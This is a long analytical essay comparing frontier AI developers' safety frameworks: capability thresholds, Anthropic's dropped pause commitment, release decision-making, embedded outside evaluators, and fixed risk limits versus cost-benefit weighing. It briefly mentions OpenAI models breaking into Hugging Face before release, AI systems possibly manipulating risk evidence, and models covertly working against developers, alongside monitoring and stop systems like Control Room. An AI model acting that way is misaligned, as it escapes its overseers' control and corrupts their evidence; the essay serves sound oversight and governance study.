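Anthropic admits that the research threshold has been hard to define precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic added that AI tools could be speeding up research dramatically without meeting this test if other factors were slowing progress by as much. Someone mainly worried about a company's dependence on AI systems that do research and that it can't fully check might have set the threshold elsewhere.

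OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked harms in 2025, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and noted that an earlier version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European rules. This document includes a related harm, "harmful manipulation", along with cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI says its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so the company works with two lists of harms, one of which regulators influenced.

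Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. That version also covered weapons, cyber-attacks, automated AI research and, more tentatively, models that might undermine human control. Its thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels, mark abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards.

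Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but it was unusually definite about what Meta would do. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. It would withhold a model that gave attackers significant help without making such an attack possible. The word "uniquely" makes the first threshold depend on existing tools, so a model might not reach it if attackers could already do the same thing some other way.

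### What a developer has to show

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it doesn't deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model with Critical capability, the same condition applies during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A developer that can't meet this condition has to stop work on the model, so the condition governs halting as well as release. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

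*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from the time, objects that the safeguards sections generally do not specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A developer can meet a requirement to have monitoring without showing that the monitoring catches, say, nine attempts in ten, or how confident the developer is in that figure.

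Under Google's 2025 rule, the company could make a model generally available only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate for each critical capability level the model had reached. Anthropic also relies on arguments, because it found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid". For CB-1, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

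People can read those words very differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a small group from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. One reader will say that the risk has doubled, and another that it has risen by a hundredth of a percentage point. Both are correct, and the policy contains no figure that would decide between them. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate.

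### Benefits

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". This puts the last of the five steps from test to decision in a public document. Anthropic's policy separates the factual contents of a report, such as test results and safeguards, from its analysis of risk, much as the Red Book recommended for regulators. But Anthropic doesn't say how large a benefit would justify a given risk, or how it would compare benefits such as faster medical research with risks such as a small chance of an epidemic.

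If Anthropic thinks AI across the industry poses a high level of risk, and defends a release partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers, it has to say more about the benefits. One consideration it lists is its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. This may be a real benefit, but almost any successful release helps a company stay influential, so the consideration will favour release nearly every time. Anthropic also estimates for itself how much this benefit is worth.

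Meta wrote in 2025 that it looked for ways to reduce risk without eliminating the benefits it hoped to deliver. OpenAI's rule about High models doesn't mention benefits, but they can still affect the decision, because whoever judges what is "sufficient" may ask for less when the model seems more useful.

### What rivals have done

Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

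The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a rival's level in one step, but it protects less against a series of steps. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 85%. If the rival then dropped to 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still have the stronger safeguards. The condition about overall risk would prevent this if OpenAI compared each change with the original level of risk, but not if it used the level just before the change.

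In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had included a footnote saying that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

### How Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

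Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central commitment, according to the changelog, was "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't implement those safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels". Somebody at Anthropic had to decide what counted as "sufficiently far away" or "acceptable". But unless the company used its exception for when rivals were careless, the standard concerned the absolute risk from its own models.

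On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a two-part policy. One part covers what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, including maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse, publishing Risk Reports and setting itself public safety goals. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

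Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can secure the result they would all prefer. It argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

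Whether a pause by Anthropic would reduce total risk depends on how much its research and example lower the risk from other developers. Suppose AI developers together create 10 units of risk, 2 of them from Anthropic's models. A pause removes those 2. If Anthropic's influence had been keeping the others' risk 3 units lower, their risk rises from 8 to 11, which is more than the original total. If its influence had been lowering their risk by only 1 unit, the total falls to 9. Nobody has measured this influence, and Anthropic, which has to estimate it, would lose money by pausing.

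Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but made them depend on what its competitors do. In these commitments, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic has to know | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
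| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

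The table omits the case Anthropic used to justify the change, that of a close rival with weak safeguards. In that case, the company promises only to "strongly consider pausing", wording that follows a clarification it made in April 2026. A model that crosses only CB-2 also doesn't trigger either commitment to delay, because it isn't "highly capable" in the required sense.

Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so neither commitment applies when it is unsure. This puts the burden of proof on the case for waiting, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which scenario it is in. By contrast, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that it had suspended training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable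 standards, even though this hurt its competitive position.

Semafor reported Anthropic's February policy change as an easing of safety restrictions to avoid slowing development, and Transformer called it "The end of voluntary pauses". Stelling, Murray and colleagues had already raised the main objection to policies that depend on competitors in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), where they warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards weaken over time. If every developer may continue because the others are continuing, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, and none stops. A commitment to pause is also most useful when rivals are careless, but the new policy contains no such commitment for that case.

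OpenAI's suspension shows that a leading developer can stop on its own for a while. But IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* put OpenAI's autumn stoppage at 11 days. Anthropic's argument is about longer pauses, and 11 days is weak evidence of whether a company could survive a pause of a year.

Anthropic proposes rules that bind every developer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation and says that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". Not everyone accepts this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It says that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

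### Who recommends and who decides

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy.

The experts therefore argue for conclusions as well as reporting measurements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for several claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions) is low, and that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Arguing for these claims reduces the danger that evaluators and directors each assume the other has judged whether the tests were good enough. But the same draft also has to explain whether the benefits justify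 the risks, and expertise in misalignment doesn't qualify anyone to settle that.

The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the risk assessment. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision after the two officials have approved the report. They have to approve it only if a comparison with the risk from other developers' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This rule wouldn't require the board's approval to release a model for its large benefits if the officials considered its absolute risk modest.

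The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves these changes in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic has added some checks on this concentration of roles. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously, with a board member able to receive reports that concern the officer. About once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. These arrangements make it easier for people to object, but don't give them the power to stop a release.

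OpenAI separates recommending from deciding more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, judges which safeguards would be sufficient for a model and recommends them. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 on managing risk from training to deployment, safety reviews cover internal use as well as release, so an adviser's objection can affect a decision before customers are waiting for the model.

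In both companies, the people who make the final decision also answer for revenue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that its culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A lawsuit's allegations aren't findings, but the decision-makers' responsibility for revenue gives outsiders a reason to ask for more evidence than they would from someone with nothing to gain.

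In the release rule, W is the loss from withholding a safe model. An executive whose pay depends on sales has reason to set W too high. An official with no commercial responsibility, who is blamed only for disasters, has reason to set it at zero. Her cut-off would then be zero too, so she would never release a model with any chance of being dangerous. A company could ask people with different responsibilities for separate estimates of W and record how it combined them.

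Anthropic also sets some of its own goals and judges whether it has met them. In February 2026 it aimed to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The stated benchmark and deadline make the goal easier to check than a promise of "adequate" testing, although Anthropic chose the benchmark and judged the result itself.

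### Safety cases before training continues

Most release criteria apply when a model is nearly ready, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes, so the model can acquire new habits and skills during the run.

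OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of misalignment incidents. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It expects that making AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody fully anticipated. In its proposal, OpenAI is therefore much firmer about requiring documentation than about how convincing it has to be.

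OpenAI had put part of the idea into practice by the end of the year. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room as a central system that gives every research job an identifier. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The software that runs the model requests authorization from Control Room before producing an answer. If staff or a monitoring model orders a stop, Control Room denies the request and output ends within 35 seconds.

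Deciding what happens when a safeguard fails requires a judgement about which error is worse. When Control Room fails, it blocks every request until engineers restore it. OpenAI accepts that a fault may needlessly halt research because it considers that better than letting models run without a working off switch. Someone also has to decide how suspicious an action must look to the monitor before it triggers a stop.

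These precautions take money and time. OpenAI said in August 2026 that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. According to IT之家's summary of the November post, the company conceded that safety cases slow down releases but make it more confident about going ahead. A company's willingness to use 20% of its computing power on monitoring is some evidence of how seriously it takes the risk, and better evidence than the word "sufficiently", but it doesn't show that 20% is enough.

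Employees using a model internally may give it access to the internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. At that stage, according to IT之家, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment, system-level protection and live monitoring than on isolation. A safety case for an isolated training run can't simply carry over to internal use, because it may have depended mainly on the model having no access to other systems.

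### Outside evaluators with access like employees'

Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see Risk Reports with almost nothing removed. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. They publish comments on the company's reasoning, including any disagreement with its main claims, and Anthropic can restrict them only to protect confidential information.

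Anthropic has to arrange an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions would keep an outside expert from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers have about 30 days to comment. Anthropic aims, but does not commit, to have them finish before the board and the Trust consider the report. Their criticism may therefore arrive after the release decision, when it can damage the company's reputation but cannot easily change the outcome.

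In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine raw results and hear from staff who disagreed, whereas reviewers who read a finished report depend on what its writers chose to include.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

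- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

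OpenAI says assessors can see some of its source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

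The assessors can see far less than an employee can. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

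thezvi makes a further objection that bears directly on who judges sufficiency. None of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest, because OpenAI intends to give it information in early 2027 about how test results influence release decisions. For now, an assessor can report that the company's monitors miss certain behaviour, but not that its leadership overruled advisers who thought the monitoring inadequate, unless somebody tells the assessor and OpenAI confirms it.

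OpenAI's principles for outside audits, published in September, draw a similar boundary. According to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), auditors will check whether evidence supports the company's safety claims and whether it kept to its stated conditions. The parties agree on the scope in advance and register the claims. Within the five steps, auditors can challenge the move from measurement to claim and the estimate of residual risk, but OpenAI still decides how much of that risk is tolerable.

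### Grading twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a developer would score if it adopted the best existing practice on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 50%. Their averages are 37.5% and 25%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 62.5%. Across the twelve real frameworks, a developer that did this would score 54%, three times the median.

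| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Developers could improve most in governance by copying one another's practices. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The best existing practices score lowest in analysis, which suggests that part of the problem there is a lack of known methods. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

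The percentages depend on the graders' ideal, which they took mainly from a framework by Siméon Campos, himself one of the graders, and others. Different weights would give different scores, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They assessed whether documents contained commitments, not how good the commitments were or whether companies kept them. The grading also predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026, so the 34% applies to the earlier version, which still included the commitment to pause.

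The finding on risk tolerance depends less on the weights. Stelling and colleagues use the term to mean a company's overall risk threshold, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining one. The companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or descriptive. A company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one in practice through the safeguards it accepts.

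Suppose a developer releases a model once its classifiers stop 99% of dangerous requests. It has accepted the harm from the remaining 1%, but nobody has said how much harm that is. If the developer settles for 98% next year, twice as many dangerous requests will get through, and an outsider can't show that it has broken a limit on harm because it never set one.

The law may make companies less willing to write such limits down. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable" than a promise to stop 99% of dangerous requests.

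## Fixed limits on risk, or weighing case by case

A developer that promises to keep risks "acceptable" can decide later what it meant. It could instead announce a limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and hold back any model that exceeds it. Or it could set no limit and compare each model's dangers with its benefits. Both approaches need value judgements, but supporters of a fixed limit want to make most of them once, before any results come in, while supporters of weighing want to make them again for each model.

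### Limits in other industries

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that AI developers should start setting risk thresholds, as other dangerous industries have done for decades. They give the example of a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of dying because of a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million per year. Between those fixed limits, the scheme leaves room to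 weigh costs against benefits. Operators have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Some regulators set their limits by studying the risks people already accept, for example when driving. A few, mainly in shipping, did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to have copied another industry or country, which may be why so many use one in a million per year as the limit on an individual's risk of death. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The one-in-ten-million figure that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration for AI falls within that range. An AI developer that wanted to copy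 an existing limit would still have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

Some limits also reflect a particular aversion to disasters. The Dutch nuclear industry's rule allows an accident that kills ten people a yearly probability of one in 100,000, but one that kills 1,000 people only one in a billion. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but must be 10,000 times as rare. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would have required it to be 100 times as rare. How much stricter to be than that was a value judgement, which accident statistics could not have determined.

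### Why fix the limit first

Koessler and colleagues' most persuasive argument is that setting a limit in advance guards against motivated reasoning. A company that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to conclude that the estimated risk is acceptable, unless it has already said how much risk it would accept. A limit also gives the company a reason to act on its risk estimates. Limits for different dangers can use the same units, such as expected deaths, so a developer can check whether it is being far stricter about cyber-attacks than about biological weapons.

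In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyber-attacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. A model reaches the weapons threshold when it is substantially more useful for planning and carrying out an attack than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They write that "Intolerable risks are absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. For risks that are serious but not yet intolerable, they accept weighing risks against benefits and ask regulators for guidance on how to do it.

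Calling a risk absolute doesn't settle where a developer should set the limit. Almost any capable model has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a developer that refused every such chance would release almost nothing. Raman and colleagues recognise this and say that a threshold shouldn't be so low that any detectable increase in danger crosses it. Somebody still has to choose a point between "detectable" and "severe", and presumably has to consider benefits when choosing it.

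Fixed limits may also make it easier to refuse a release. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, describe them as one of the only mechanisms that might make a company willing to turn one down. The article doesn't test this prediction, but it is plausible, because an executive who wants to stop a launch is in a stronger position if the company has already published the condition that the model fails to meet.

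### What a limit leaves out

One objection to a limit on harm is that it leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Suppose one model would cause three expected deaths a year through misuse and prevent 500 through better diagnosis, while another would cause one and prevent none. Under a limit of two expected deaths, the developer would withhold the first and release the second. Any limit that considers only harm can produce this result. In terms of the release rule, the developer has fixed its cut-off for p in advance, although W, the loss from withholding a safe model, may be far greater for one model than for another.

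Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators should count benefits when they set the limit. Regulators can allow more risk from a more beneficial activity, and then ignore benefits when checking whether a particular plant or aircraft complies. This works fairly well for power stations, which all produce electricity. It is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, because nobody knows when the limit is set what the next model will be good for. Maritime regulators have worked out how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, using company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect much of what AI contributes, such as basic scientific advances.

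Weighing total lives saved against total lives lost leaves out who bears the risk. The people saved by better diagnosis may not be the people killed by an attack. Fixed limits can account for this, at least roughly. For example, American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

A second objection to fixed limits is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rest mostly on risk models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. Suppose three competent teams put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from the same AI model at one in a billion, one in ten million and one in 10,000. If the limit were one in a million, the decision would depend on which team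 the developer had hired.

This problem is serious, but it is no reason to prefer weighing, because a board that weighs harms against benefits needs the same probability and an estimate of the benefits as well. Ziosi and colleagues, in their April 2026 review of open problems, note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and that it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly. One alternative they mention is robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures to find one that does tolerably well in most of them. The choice then depends less on a single probability, but the method is largely untested for frontier AI.

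Weighing risks against benefits does not necessarily favour release. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an opinion piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should estimate the total risk their work poses to society and halt if it exceeds the expected benefits. They suspect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable even with the benefits included. They also argue that uncertainty does not excuse a developer from giving a number, and that it should publish its best guess, state the uncertainty, and revise the estimate as it learns more. None of the five company frameworks they reviewed, all from March 2025 or earlier, stated how much residual risk the company would accept.

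The stronger argument for a fixed limit is that it removes one opportunity for self-deception, because a board can't justify a release by raising its estimate of the benefits after seeing the risk. The board can still press its staff for a lower estimate of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues concede that a limit increases the temptation to do so. They suggest, among other remedies, having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody estimates the whole risk. This helps only if the assessors aren't all biased in the same direction. If five assessors each lower the probability of their stage by 20%, the combined estimate falls by about two-thirds, because the probabilities are multiplied.

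### Informing a decision without settling it

Koessler and colleagues think that while risk estimates remain unreliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A developer would compare its estimate with the threshold and also consider capability tests, expert judgement and good engineering practice. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the developer might have to commission further outside tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. As estimates improve, developers could rely on the thresholds more directly.

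How much this compromise achieves depends on what "inform" means. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might leave a safeguard unchanged even after finding that it is triggered too late to keep risk within the limit, because the model's abilities are very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Both reasons may be sound, but a company eager to release would give the same ones, which brings back the motivated reasoning that the limit was supposed to prevent. An automatic duty to notify the board seems more useful, because it has an effect even when the estimate is poor and doesn't require anyone to treat the estimate as accurate.

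### Capability thresholds and the harm behind them

In the meantime, most developers use capability thresholds as a substitute for limits on risk, because testing whether a model can find software flaws is much more reliable than estimating how much damage will follow. But inferring a level of harm from an ability requires assumptions about what people will do with it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer adds safeguards once a model raises a novice's chance of building a biological weapon by five percentage points, and that each successful attack kills 1,000 people. If two novices make the attempt each year, a model at the threshold adds 100 expected deaths a year. If 20 do, the same model, with the same test score, adds 1,000. By choosing five points, the developer has accepted one of these totals, perhaps without calculating it. The total will also change if more people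 want to attack or if governments stockpile better vaccines, even though the threshold stays the same.

Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They note that this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have prepared. It could presumably also make thresholds too lenient if there are many attackers and defences are weak.

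They would have developers work in the opposite direction. A developer would first state how much risk it accepts, then work out how a system's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the limit. In the example, a developer that accepted 50 expected deaths and expected two attempts a year would set its threshold at 2.5 points, not five. The method still requires a value judgement, but the developer makes it in the first step, where an outsider can find it and object to it.

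Few published thresholds allow this kind of check. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that the cyber thresholds in companies' 2025 frameworks generally contained no explicit probabilities. Some did contain other numbers. One company's threshold applied when a model cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, which leaves out how much harm the cheaper attacks would do. Another company defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, without giving the likelihood of that harm.

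Jackson and colleagues suggest building Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability for each link. A network for phishing might connect the persuasiveness of a model's messages to the number of successful frauds. When evaluators learn more about one variable, the network updates the estimates for the others. Where data are scarce, experts supply the figures, and the figures they are more confident about count for more. Building the network would make explicit the assumptions about attackers that a capability threshold leaves unstated. But a network built mostly on guesses still produces a precise-looking number, and a board could easily trust it too much.

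### Marginal risk and its baseline

Developers can also avoid stating total risk by estimating marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the better measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyber-attacks, because it isolates what the AI system contributes. They insist on expressing the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

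The choice of baseline can matter more than anything evaluators measure. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack would be 1.0% without AI models, is 1.4% with the models already available, and would be 1.5% if a developer released a new one. After the release, the risk would be 50% higher than it would be without AI models, but only about 7%, or 0.1 percentage points, higher than it is now. Both comparisons are correct, but using the first holds the developer partly responsible for the risk added by earlier models, while using the second takes that risk as given.

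Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use a mixture of baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's own previous model and competitors' models. Two companies could therefore report a "small" marginal risk and mean different things. A single company could also pick whichever baseline made its new model look safest, unless it had committed to one beforehand.

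### Five small increases

A baseline that moves with each release creates a further problem. As an illustration only, suppose that society faces 100 units of risk and that a developer releases any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the last one. It then releases five models, each of which adds exactly 10%:

| Model | Total risk after release | Increase over previous total | Increase over original total |
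|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

All five models pass, and total risk rises by 61%, though nobody decided that a 61% rise was acceptable. After three more such models, the risk would have more than doubled. If the developer had instead limited total risk to 25% above the original 100 units, it would have stopped at the third model.

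Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", as the table shows. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Jackson and colleagues worry that people will gradually come to regard intolerable risks as normal. A principle in European transport regulation also uses existing systems as the baseline, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall, so risk cannot compound from one system to the next.

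The table is based on the assumptions that the danger from each model adds to the danger from earlier ones and that defences stay the same, so it doesn't show that risk from AI is actually growing in this way. If software companies used each new model to repair their products, the total risk might rise more slowly or even fall. The example does show that a developer using this test couldn't tell which was happening, because the test doesn't measure the total.

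People who defend judging releases by marginal risk can reply that a developer controls only its own next decision. If a rival already offers a model equivalent to the fifth, withholding the fifth would leave total risk almost unchanged and deprive customers of a useful product. A board should take this argument seriously, because a decision ought to depend on the difference it makes.

The reply depends on the models being equivalent. A rival's model that runs behind strong safeguards is not equivalent to one whose weights anybody can download, even if their test scores match. Raman and colleagues are especially wary of such comparisons for models with published weights, which nobody can take back. A rival's expected release is an even weaker basis for the reply. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count models that don't exist yet, each may behave recklessly partly because it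 expects the others to.

A developer can use both measures. A board could learn that a model adds 10% to the present risk and that the risk has risen by 61% since the series began. It might accept the defenders' reply for this release and still conclude that the total is too high.

### Adding up different risks

A developer that keeps every individual risk within its limit may still release a dangerous model. If a model could cause a catastrophe in five unrelated ways, each with a yearly probability just under one in 10,000, the yearly probability of at least one is nearly five in 10,000. American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a simple version of this problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

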